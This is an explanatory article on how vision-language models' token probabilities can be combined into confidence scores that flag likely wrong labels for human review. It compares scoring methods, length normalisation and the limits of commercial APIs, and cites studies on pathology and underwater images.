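# Token-level uncertainty as a sign of wrong labels from vision-language models

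## How a vision-language model produces a label and a confidence

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. If you show it a microscope picture and ask which of nine tissue types the picture contains, it will usually name one. Companies and research groups use VLMs to label images in bulk, because they can often switch to a new set of classes just by changing the prompt. Some of the labels are wrong. The model writes its answer piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece. Averaging these probabilities gives one score per answer, and the idea is that wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones.

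Image datasets are often too large for people to check every label. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes the standard workflow as having a model label the images first and people review and correct its work. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a community hospital that may have a single generalist pathologist. A model would label patches of colon tissue, rank them by confidence, send the lowest-ranked share to a specialist and confirm the rest automatically. Researchers call this selective prediction. The two models they tested labelled only 40.6% and 35.5% of patches correctly, far too few for actual use, but the study was about the models' confidence. Where the labels are good, model labelling can save a lot of human work. In *Towards Autopilot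 Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that model labels at TikTok cut human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content, while matching the labelling quality of human annotators.

Such a queue uses the score only to rank labels, so scores ranging from 0.97 to 0.99 would work well if the wrong labels had the lowest scores.

"Mislabelled" here means that the model's own label is wrong. The reference labels in a dataset may also be wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the original labels on the validation images of ImageNet-1k, the best-known benchmark for image classification, were incorrect, and that a third of the images deserved more than one label. Such errors distort tests of a score, because a wrong reference label makes a correct answer look like a confident error.

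### From the image to the end of the answer

In *Assessing Vision–Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave four open models underwater photographs and one fixed prompt. The prompt asked the models to list and count all visible animals, vegetation, objects and trash, and to write "None" for any absent category. A typical line of output was "Objects: 1 plastic bottle", which is short enough to use as an example here.

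The image goes first to a vision encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the common design, in which the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and updates each vector using information from the others until it reflects both its own patch and the scene around it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, then averages over neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of features into one token and accepts images at their original resolution, so the number of tokens varies with image size (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

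A small connecting network then converts the visual tokens to the vector size that the language model uses. The patch vectors then sit in the language model's context like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. Two older models, Flamingo and IDEFICS, instead feed the visual features into the language model's middle layers. All of these models produce their output in the same way.

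The prompt arrives as text tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds many tens of thousands of entries. A long class name may take several. Image and prompt together form the context, and from it the language model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. This number is the logit, and a higher logit means a more favoured continuation. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

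p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is five points higher is about 148 times as probable, so a modest difference in logits can produce near-certainty.

Suppose the model has written "Objects: 1 plastic" and must continue. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity only four tokens compete.

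| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 5 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| bag | 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| cup | 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| net | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Choosing a token from this distribution is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "bottle", while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is a number that divides all logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Temperature zero is the conventional name for greedy decoding, and both the underwater study and the tissue study used it to get repeatable labels. As the temperature falls towards zero, the adjusted distribution puts all the probability on one token, so a confidence read from it would be 1 for every answer. A usable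 confidence therefore has to come from the softmax at temperature 1, regardless of how the token is chosen.

The model appends "bottle" to the context and runs again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Each probability is therefore conditional on the image, the prompt and everything the model has already written. If the object is made of glass, the mistake is at "plastic", and "bottle" may still get a high probability because it naturally follows that word. Even a short answer produces a series of probabilities, many of them for words and colons that the prompt largely dictated. The visual tokens have no such probabilities because the model only receives them as input.

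A model can also output a confidence in words or numbers if prompted. This confidence is ordinary output text with its own token probabilities, and it can be quite uninformative. For example, MedGemma, the medical model in the tissue study, produced the same number for 96% of the patches.

### From text to a class

A vision-language model outputs text, but a label is one of a fixed set of classes, so someone has to write a rule that maps the text to a class. Yousaf and colleagues mapped each answer to one of four categories. In the invented example, this rule maps both "bottle" and "bag" to "object", so the token probability of 0.70 reflects uncertainty between two words that doesn't affect the label.

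Mapping rules can also introduce errors. An early parser in the study by Sinhal and colleagues searched the whole response for class names in a fixed order, so it read a phrase like "background ... no tissue or debris" as the class "debris". It disagreed with a stricter parser on 193 of 10,004 MedGemma labels. No confidence score could be expected to find such cases, because the model had named a different class from the one the parser recorded.

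Models sometimes give answers outside the list of allowed labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that this happened even when the prompt included all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Strict matching counts every such answer as an error. When the researchers instead assigned each one to the class name closest in meaning, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels rose from 43.4% to 52.7%, while GPT-4o's rose by one point. They also had to treat pairs such as "notebook computer" and "laptop" as equivalent. The number of labels counted as wrong therefore depends partly on how answers are mapped to classes, which is worth settling before judging any score.

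None of this applies to contrastive models such as CLIP, which many papers also call vision-language models, because they don't generate text. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) describes how CLIP classifies an image. CLIP turns the image into a vector and does the same with a short phrase for each class ("a photo of a" followed by the class name). It then measures the similarity of the image to each phrase and applies the softmax to those similarities, which gives one probability per class, with all of them summing to one. These probabilities can still mislead, and Lin and colleagues observe that such models give high scores to misclassified images. But they are probabilities over labels, whereas the softmax of a generating model covers every token in its vocabulary. Some systems combine the two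 approaches. The first-stage labeller at TikTok is a generating model to which Chen and colleagues added a classification head, a final layer with one output per class, so it produces a confidence the way a classifier does.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first used softmax probabilities to find errors in plain classifiers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that the highest class probability for a test image tended to be lower when the prediction was wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the figures were 93% and 87%.

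The same probabilities were badly off when taken at face value. Wrong predictions on MNIST had an average probability of 86%, and a digit classifier given random noise assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but a good way to compare examples, a distinction that every later use of the method relies on.

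A text generator makes one decision per token, whereas a classifier makes one per image, so the generator's token scores need to be combined. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) averaged the log-probabilities of the words in each translated sentence. Separately, they averaged the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next words. They assumed that a more confident decoder translates better, and compared the scores with human ratings in six language pairs. The scores correlated well enough with the ratings to rival systems trained to estimate translation quality. They also noted that an average can hide a very doubtful word, since word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5.

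Most uncertainty methods for VLMs are adapted from work on text-only language models and concentrate on the language side, as Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) point out in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*. The underwater study is typical in that its confidence measure is the highest softmax probability at each position, averaged over all the tokens the model wrote.

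### Why the probability might follow correctness

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and each prediction incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is higher when a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. For example, if a model gives its answers a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, its average loss is 0.696, treating each question as simply right or wrong. A probability of 60% would give the lowest possible average loss, 0.673.

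*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches its accuracy if and only if no simple adjustment of that confidence would lower the loss. The paper conjectures that ordinary pretraining leaves no such adjustment to make, provided the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. In more than 650 evaluations on text-only questions, the confidence of nearly all models with only pretraining closely matched their accuracy when they answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, and confidence also failed to match accuracy on mathematical problems when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

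This is somewhat encouraging for the method. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 50 answers and counting how many meant the same thing, not by using the token probabilities of a single answer. The models people use for labelling have also nearly always had the further training. Qwen3-VL, for example, finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but does not reward calibrated probabilities.

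In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) go further and argue that token probabilities should not be used as probabilities of events at all. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model rewarded for correctly guessing the next toss does best by always saying "heads", with probability 1. On this view, instruction-trained models are overconfident because their training rewards it. Wagner and Abend would instead have the model state its probability in words, though they concede that current models often do this poorly (MedGemma, for example, repeats a single figure). Their argument is a strong reason not to read a token probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. It is a weaker objection to using token probabilities to rank labels, since the order can still be useful when the probabilities are heavily inflated. Ranking would fail too if training pushed the probabilities of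 both right and wrong answers so close to 1 that no usable order remained.

### What else moves the probability

A token probability belongs to a particular string, and several strings can express the same label. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for the same limited probability although either would be a correct answer. Suppose a VLM gives "laptop" 0.50 and "notebook" 0.45 for one photo, and "laptop" 0.60 and "tablet" 0.40 for another. The model is nearly certain what the first object is and undecided about the second, but the first label gets the lower score and so goes to the reviewer sooner. Entropy has the same weakness, because splitting probability between synonyms raises it just as splitting probability between different labels does.

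*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition does not change the chosen answer when the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Even then, the winning string's score drops by the probability that goes to its synonyms. Listing the permitted class names in the prompt should reduce this loss, but models do not always keep to the list, as the stray ImageNet answers show.

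The opposite distortion occurs when patterns in language give a label a high probability that the picture does not justify. Models trained on text tend to call bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In an example from Hoche and colleagues, a VLM is shown a picture of a blue orange and asked what colour it is, and may answer "orange" with high confidence. The probability alone does not show whether it came from the image or from the wording of the question. Running the model again without the image and comparing the two distributions gives some indication of how much the image contributed.

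## Turning token probabilities into one score per answer

A labelling run gives a probability for every token of every answer, but sorting the labels for review requires one number per label. Some scores use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and others use the whole distribution at each position. The scores often rank answers in much the same order, but some require data that commercial providers do not return for every model.

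Suppose a model answers a question about an underwater photograph with "The object is a crab", where each word is one token and the five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.52. The first four words would be the same for almost any object, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the word "crab".

### Scores from the tokens the model wrote

In the formulas below, L is the number of tokens in the answer and p(l) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position l. Logarithms are natural.

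| Score | Formula | Crab answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | (1/L) Σ p(l) | 0.89 |
| Mean log-probability | (1/L) Σ log p(l) | −0.145 |
| Geometric mean | exp(mean log-probability) | 0.865 |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | 1.16 |
| Sequence probability | p(1) × p(2) × … × p(L) | 0.484 |
| Lowest token probability | min p(l) | 0.52 |

Mean token probability is the easiest score to explain, but it is the least sensitive to one doubtful word. A single token can lower it by at most 1/L, which is 0.20 here. If the probability of "crab" fell from 0.52 to 0.10, the mean would only fall from 0.89 to 0.81.

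The mean log-probability reacts more strongly to an unlikely token, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. In the example, "crab" accounts for 90% of the total log-probability, and if its probability were 0.10, the geometric mean would fall to 0.62. Fomicheva and colleagues complain that an average can hide a very doubtful word, and the geometric mean partly solves this problem. In their example, it is 0.30 for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.50 when both are 0.5.

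Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so a high perplexity means low confidence. Ranking answers by confidence gives the same order whether the score is perplexity, the geometric mean or the mean log-probability, so there is no point in testing the three against each other.

Sequence probability is the chance that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly this sentence. The lowest token probability depends on one token alone, so the four easy words can't dilute it. But that token may have nothing to do with the label. An unusual opening word, for example, could set the score for the whole answer.

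Score names can mislead readers who compare papers. Yousaf and colleagues use "MSP" for their averaged top-token probability, which equals the mean token probability when the model decodes greedily. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses "MSP" for sequence probability. *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses "AvgProb" for the mean negative log-probability, so a high value is a sign of doubt.

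### Why length matters

Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of two tokens scores 0.90, one of ten tokens 0.60 and one of twenty tokens 0.36. Welch and colleagues describe this decline as exponential in answer length. Sorting answers from lowest to highest sequence probability would send wordy answers and long class names to the reviewer first.

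Length normalisation divides the summed log-probability by L, as the mean log-probability and perplexity do. All three answers above then get a geometric mean of 0.95. But this can overcorrect. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.60, and another is a four-token name whose first token has probability 0.60 and whose other three have 0.99 each, because they complete a name the model has already begun. The model was about equally unsure which class to name in both cases. The sequence probabilities are 0.60 and 0.58, which is close to right, but the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.87. The long name looks much safer after normalising only because the average includes three tokens that were easy to predict.

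Whether to normalise for length depends on why some answers are longer. The product of token probabilities is the better choice if the extra tokens merely finish a class name. But if longer answers contain more real decisions or more freely chosen wording, the product gives them lower scores for reasons unrelated to the label.

Welch and colleagues compared sequence probability with perplexity, which normalises for length, on Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring only the final answer. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. When the model answered without reasoning first, sequence probability scored 0.525 and perplexity 0.498 on OK-VQA, a set of open-ended questions about images. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, they scored 0.432 and 0.406. There was no real difference on photographs of cat and dog breeds (0.710 and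 0.711). The two scores were identical on the fourth benchmark, MMMU-Pro-Vision, as they would be if each answer were one token long. Normalising brought no meaningful improvement on any of the four datasets and gave slightly worse results on two, which suggests that short answers don't need it.

When a label is exactly one token long, the choice between the mean, geometric mean, product and minimum doesn't matter, because all four equal that token's probability.

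### Scores from the whole distribution

The probability of the written token doesn't show how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. Three other scores use that information. In their definitions, p(l, v) is the probability of vocabulary entry v at position l.

- Mean margin is the average of p₁(l) − p₂(l), the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position. Yousaf and colleagues call it the probability confidence score.
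- Mean token entropy is the average of H(l) = −Σ p(l, v) log p(l, v), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.
- Mean Gini impurity, or DeepGini, is the average of G(l) = 1 − Σ p(l, v)². At one position it equals the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution would differ.

A high margin means confidence, while high entropy and high impurity mean doubt. One sentence in the underwater study reverses this for impurity, but the study's formulas and results use the correct direction.

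The margin depends only on the two most likely tokens, so it is low when their probabilities are close. Entropy and impurity depend on every token. Impurity squares the probabilities, which makes small ones almost negligible, while a long tail of unlikely tokens can add a lot to the entropy.

Two invented distributions for the last token of the crab answer show how far these scores can disagree. In the first, "crab" has a probability of 0.52, one alternative, such as "lobster", has 0.40, and a third word has 0.08. In the second, "crab" again has 0.52, but the remaining 0.48 is split evenly among 48 tokens. The table's averages over the whole answer are calculated as if each of the four earlier words had just one alternative.

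| Score | Last token, one close rival | Last token, 48 weak rivals | Whole answer, one close rival | Whole answer, 48 weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of written token | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Margin | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.91 | 2.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Gini impurity | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The answer with one close rival is less certain than the other when measured by margin, but more certain when measured by entropy or impurity. Scores based only on the written tokens are the same for both answers.

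If the probabilities were accurate and every token stood for a different label, both answers would have the same 48% chance of being wrong, and there would be no reason to review one before the other. Margin and entropy can therefore help only where the probabilities are off or several tokens mean the same label. A second token that is almost as probable as the first may mean that the model often confuses two classes, which is a reason to use the margin. Probability spread over many tokens may mean that the model has not recognised the object, which is a reason to use entropy, but it may also mean that the same answer can begin in many ways.

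Something similar happened with real models in the underwater study, where two models looked equally certain on some measures but not on others. Across the study's two datasets, InstructBLIP and DeepSeek-VL2 had the same average top-token probability (0.77) and the same average impurity (0.31), but InstructBLIP had a higher average entropy (1.00 versus 0.84) and a smaller average margin (0.69 versus 0.72). InstructBLIP seems to have spread the remaining probability over more tokens, which raises entropy but barely affects impurity.

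The choice of score may not matter much for ranking answers, though. In Welch and colleagues' results without reasoning, sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy had rejection ratios within 0.03 of one another on each of the four benchmarks. Entropy did best on the pet breeds and MMMU-Pro-Vision, and sequence probability did best on the other two. These differences are small and come from one model, so they are a weak reason to prefer any of the three scores.

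### Logarithms, temperature and missing alternatives

The base of the logarithm changes only the units of entropy. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits. Dividing nats by 0.693 converts them to bits, so 2.55 nats is 3.68 bits. The ranking of answers stays the same, but a cut-off chosen in nats is wrong for scores in bits. Perplexity is the same in any base, as long as the exponential and the logarithm use the same one. Google's interface reports natural logarithms, according to Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In Dong's example, Gemini classified a sentence as "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.979. The next option, "Positive", had a log-probability of −4.8219, or a probability of 0.008.

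Dong recommends flagging a label for human review when the gap between the top two log-probabilities is small. This gap depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the margin defined above is their difference, so the two measures can disagree about which label is more doubtful. Top probabilities of 0.52 and 0.40 differ by 0.12, and 0.10 and 0.02 differ by 0.08, so the second pair is more doubtful by the margin. The first pair is more doubtful by the log gap, because 0.52 is 1.3 times 0.40, while 0.10 is five times 0.02.

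Temperature matters more than the base, because some software reports probabilities after applying a sampling temperature, which distorts them unevenly. At temperature 0.5, every probability is squared and then rescaled so that they sum to one. In the crab example with one close rival, the top probability rises from 0.52 to 0.62. With 48 weak rivals, it rises from 0.52 to 0.98, because squaring nearly eliminates the small probabilities. The entropies become 0.73 and 0.16 nats, so their order reverses. Changing only the temperature setting on a few answers will show whether it affects the reported probabilities.

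Log-probabilities are enough to compute the scores here, so raw logits aren't needed. A contributor to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread about Hugging Face's server software for running language models, points out that the logits can't be recovered from log-probabilities alone. But the two differ only by a constant at each position, which the softmax cancels, so it doesn't affect any of these scores.

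A harder problem is that most interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. OpenAI returns at most 20 per position, and the list may be shorter than requested, according to *Create chat completion* in its developer reference. The margin needs only two tokens, but entropy and impurity need all of them. Cutting the list hardly affects the impurity, because the squared probabilities of the dropped tokens are negligible. The effect on entropy depends on how the missing probability enters the sum. The table below shows this effect for the crab answer with 48 weak rivals, whose true entropy at the last token is 2.55 nats.

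| Treatment of the missing tokens | Top 20 returned | Top 5 returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Rescale the returned probabilities to sum to one | 1.37 | 0.36 |
| Treat the rest as a single extra token | 1.57 | 0.89 |
| Give the rest the surprise of the last returned token | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The answer with one close rival has an entropy of 0.91 nats under all of these methods, because its distribution has only three tokens. Twenty alternatives are enough to rank the two answers correctly. With five, the first three methods rank them in the wrong order, making the answer with the wider spread look more certain.

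The last method adds −r log q to the sum over the returned tokens, where r is the missing probability and q is the smallest probability returned. No missing token can be more probable than q, so the result is never higher than the true entropy. It is exact here only because all the missing tokens happen to have probability 0.01. The method needs no extra data. It is also worth storing r, since a large value is a sign that the computed entropy is unreliable.

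### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Running an open-weight model gives access to the full distribution for every token, which is partly why Yousaf and colleagues chose their four models. Storing all these distributions takes a lot of space, so it is usually easier to compute entropy and impurity while the model runs and keep only the results.

Commercial interfaces now give less access to token probabilities. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so token scores are unavailable for those two. Terra is the natural choice for labelling because OpenAI recommends it for tasks such as matching product photos to catalogue entries, but its default effort is "medium",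 so developers have to switch reasoning off.

APIs do not always return the log-probabilities their documentation describes. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. A user later reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. When only the written token's log-probability is available, a developer can compute the mean token probability and perplexity, but not the margin or the entropy.

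Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token. A year later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users say that log-probability requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had worked, then suddenly began to fail. A third, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer Interactions interface has no log-probability settings.

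These are users' reports and may be out of date within weeks. Still, a provider can evidently withdraw log-probabilities without much notice, so a labelling pipeline that depends on them should save them with each label. Where they are unavailable, the remaining options are to ask the model for its confidence or to compare several answers to the same question.

### An early comparison of means and maxima

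In 2024 Li and colleagues tested four of these aggregates as ways to detect hallucinations in vision-language models, meaning statements that the image does not support. The four were the mean and maximum of the negative log-probability and the mean and maximum of the entropy. The maximum negative log-probability is the negative log of the lowest token probability. The models were MiniGPT-4v and several versions of LLaVA, all small and now old.

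In one part of the study, Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a chair. They entered each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, rather than having the model write its own. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale to 100, where random scores would get about 49. Negative log-probability scored between 67 and 97, depending on the model and dataset, while entropy scored between 48 and 52. They concluded that probability works better than entropy on such questions.

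Entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones in this design. Each question supplied one right and one wrong entry, and both had the same entropy because the distribution before the answer doesn't depend on which word comes next. The test also makes log-probability look more effective than it would be in a review queue. Many of the wrong entries were answers the model would never have given, whereas a review queue contains only labels the model chose.

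The other part used descriptions several sentences long, and all four scores were much weaker there. For finding wrong sentences, the mean negative log-probability was the best of the four in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but it beat chance by as little as less than one point and at most 18. For whole passages, one of the two maxima was best in six of ten cases, perhaps because a long text has more easy tokens, which make an error count for less in the average. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations beat all four scores, though it needs labelled examples. Blurring the images made the mean log-probability clearly less useful.

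The mean and maximum can also both fail. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four aggregates on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot by writing tokens for its movements. Their balanced accuracy at detecting failed tasks was 0.49 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Movement tokens are quite unlike class names, so this result shows a limit on how far the method extends but is not direct evidence about labels.

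To find out why the scores did much worse on longer text, Li and colleagues added a full stop to each answer to the yes-or-no questions. For LLaVA-1.6 built on the Mistral language model, the performance of the mean negative log-probability fell from 92 to 82 on one set of questions and from 79 to 65 on another. For the other three models, it fell to between 47 and 59 across all the datasets, which is close to chance. The maximum negative log-probability did worse still, at 31 to 46. Presumably the full stop was often the less expected of the two tokens, so the maximum depended on the punctuation.

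## Choosing which tokens to count

In the crab answer, the mean token probability is 0.89, although the model gave "crab" a probability of only 0.52. If the model had answered only "crab", with the same probability, the score would have been 0.52. The longer answer scores higher because its other four words were easy to predict. Averaging entropy across tokens hides doubt about the animal in the same way.

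Averaging the label's probability with those of the other tokens barely changes the ranking if all answers share the same wording apart from the label. Suppose every answer begins "The object is a", and those four tokens have about the same probabilities each time, averaging about 0.99. The mean is then a nearly fixed amount plus a fifth of the label's probability, so it ranks the answers in nearly the same order as the label's probability would. The scores all fall between 0.79 and 0.99, so a cut-off has to be set within that narrow range.

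The order becomes unreliable when the wording varies. For the next photo, the model might write "This appears to be a crab", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. The mean is 0.83, so this answer goes to the reviewer before the first one, even though the model gave the animal's name a much higher probability this time. "This" and "appears" have low probabilities only because the sentence could have begun in other ways.

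### All tokens, some tokens or one

The table shows five common choices of what to count, applied to the crab answer. In the last row, "crab" and "lobster" are the only permitted labels and have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.40.

| What to count | Tokens in this example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | The whole response | 0.89 |
| The answer span | The final answer, here also the whole sentence | 0.89 |
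| Content words | "object" and "crab" | 0.75 |
| The label token | "crab" | 0.52 |
| Every candidate label | "crab" and "lobster", each fed to the model in turn | 0.57 |

Counting only the tokens in the answer span matters when a response contains more than the answer. Sinhal and colleagues asked for a label, a confidence from 0 to 100 and one sentence of reasoning, so an average over the whole response would mostly measure how predictable the reasoning sentence was. Using only the answer span doesn't help with the crab answer, because that sentence contains nothing else. The simplest fix is a prompt that asks for the class name alone.

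Content words can be hard to choose. For example, "object" is a noun but carries no information about the animal. The choice works better when the task determines which word matters, as in an early study of image captions. In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) fed ready-made captions to OFA, an image-captioning model, and read off the probability of each token. For about 6,500 captions, they scored only the verb. Each caption came with a matching image and one showing a different action, such as walking in water instead of swimming. With the largest version of OFA, the verb was more probable given the matching image in 89.5% of cases. OFA's own image-text matching score was higher for the right image in 81.2%. A single well-chosen word can therefore carry a lot of information, but these results don't show that the verb beats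 an average over the whole caption, because OFA's matching score is a different kind of measure.

Petryk and colleagues did average over whole captions in another test, which used 400 pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order ("a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug"). The average chose the right images for the captions in 27.0% of the pairs, compared with 10.3% for the matching score and 25% for guessing. It did slightly worse than the matching score at choosing the right captions for the images (29.3% against 30.8%). One likely reason it lost its advantage is that the captions being compared differ in fluency as well as in truth, whereas fluency has no effect when the caption is fixed and only the image changes. A review queue also has this problem, because it compares different labels.

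Petryk and colleagues left the end-of-sentence token out of every score, saying that its confidence is often poorly calibrated. Li and colleagues' experiment with an added full stop supports leaving out punctuation too.

Counting only the label token avoids dilution altogether, but that token is not always the first in the response. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) compared the first token's probability with the length-normalised probability of the whole answer, using four models and two sets of open-ended questions about images. The whole answer's probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in seven of the eight pairings of model and question set. In an answer such as "The man is looking up", the first token is "The", so its probability has little to do with where the man is looking.

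Even the first token of the class name may not identify the label. If the permitted labels include "sea star" and "sea urchin", the model might give "sea" a probability of 0.95 and then "star" only 0.55. The uncertainty between the two labels appears at the second token, so that is the label token. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.52, the probability of the full name.

The remaining option is to feed every candidate label to the model. For each permitted name, one appends the name to the prompt, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get P(k), and divides by the total over all the names:

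confidence in class k = P(k) / Σ P(j)

This covers every class, including ones the model would rarely write, and it handles names that share a first token. It takes one scoring run per class, although software that caches the computation for the image and prompt can avoid repeating most of it. It also needs the model's probabilities for text that the user supplies, which an open-weight model makes available. Sinhal and colleagues rejected the method for their nine tissue classes because it would have taken nine times as much computation. They also objected that it measures a preference among forced choices instead of the model's confidence in the answer it gave.

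The entropy over candidates can also serve as a score, but lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning Through Test-Time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that imagines views of a scene and passes the most helpful ones to a VLM, which answers a multiple-choice question. On 50 questions, views picked at random lowered the VLM's entropy over the choices more than views picked for helpfulness. But on the full set of 150 questions, when the system imagined one movement at a time, random picking was never more accurate than picking for helpfulness, with one to four views passed on.

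### Label-token confidence on tissue images

Sinhal and colleagues tested whether the probability of the label would rank labels better than the confidence number the model wrote. They had MedGemma-27b and Gemma-3-27b, the general-purpose model it comes from, label all 10,004 validation patches and 7,180 external patches of PathMNIST, a public collection of colon tissue images in nine classes. The validation patches come from 86 slides, and the external ones from 25 slides of 50 other patients. Reading the token probabilities took separate, billed calls, so this part of the study covers only 2,001 validation patches and 2,000 external ones.

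The procedure has four steps.

1. Keep the prompt unchanged and request the 20 most probable tokens at each position.
2. Find the token immediately after "LABEL:" in the response.
3. Match each of the 20 alternatives to a class by its opening letters, so that "smooth" counts as smooth muscle and "cancer" as cancer-associated stroma.
4. Divide the probability of the predicted class by the total probability of all the classes found. This is called renormalising.

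Suppose "smooth" has a probability of 0.60, "colorectal" 0.20, "debris" 0.06 and "normal" 0.04, and the other class tokens in the top 20 have a combined probability of 0.02. These probabilities add up to 0.92, so the label-token confidence for smooth muscle is 0.60 / 0.92, or about 0.65. The remaining 0.08 belongs to tokens that name no class or fall outside the top 20.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the response format and the class names. In a pilot with 50 patches per model, the label was easy to find in all 100 responses, and no two classes began with the same token. Step 4 makes the confidence too high when a class falls outside the top 20 tokens, because that class adds nothing to the total. On average, the 20 tokens included about 8.2 of the nine classes for MedGemma but only 6.7 for Gemma-3. The researchers stored only the final confidence and the number of classes found, so they could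 not work out how much probability was missing. Storing the sum of the 20 probabilities would have let them put an upper limit on the error. If that sum is 0.97 in the example, the missing classes can have at most 0.03 between them, and the true confidence is at least 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63.

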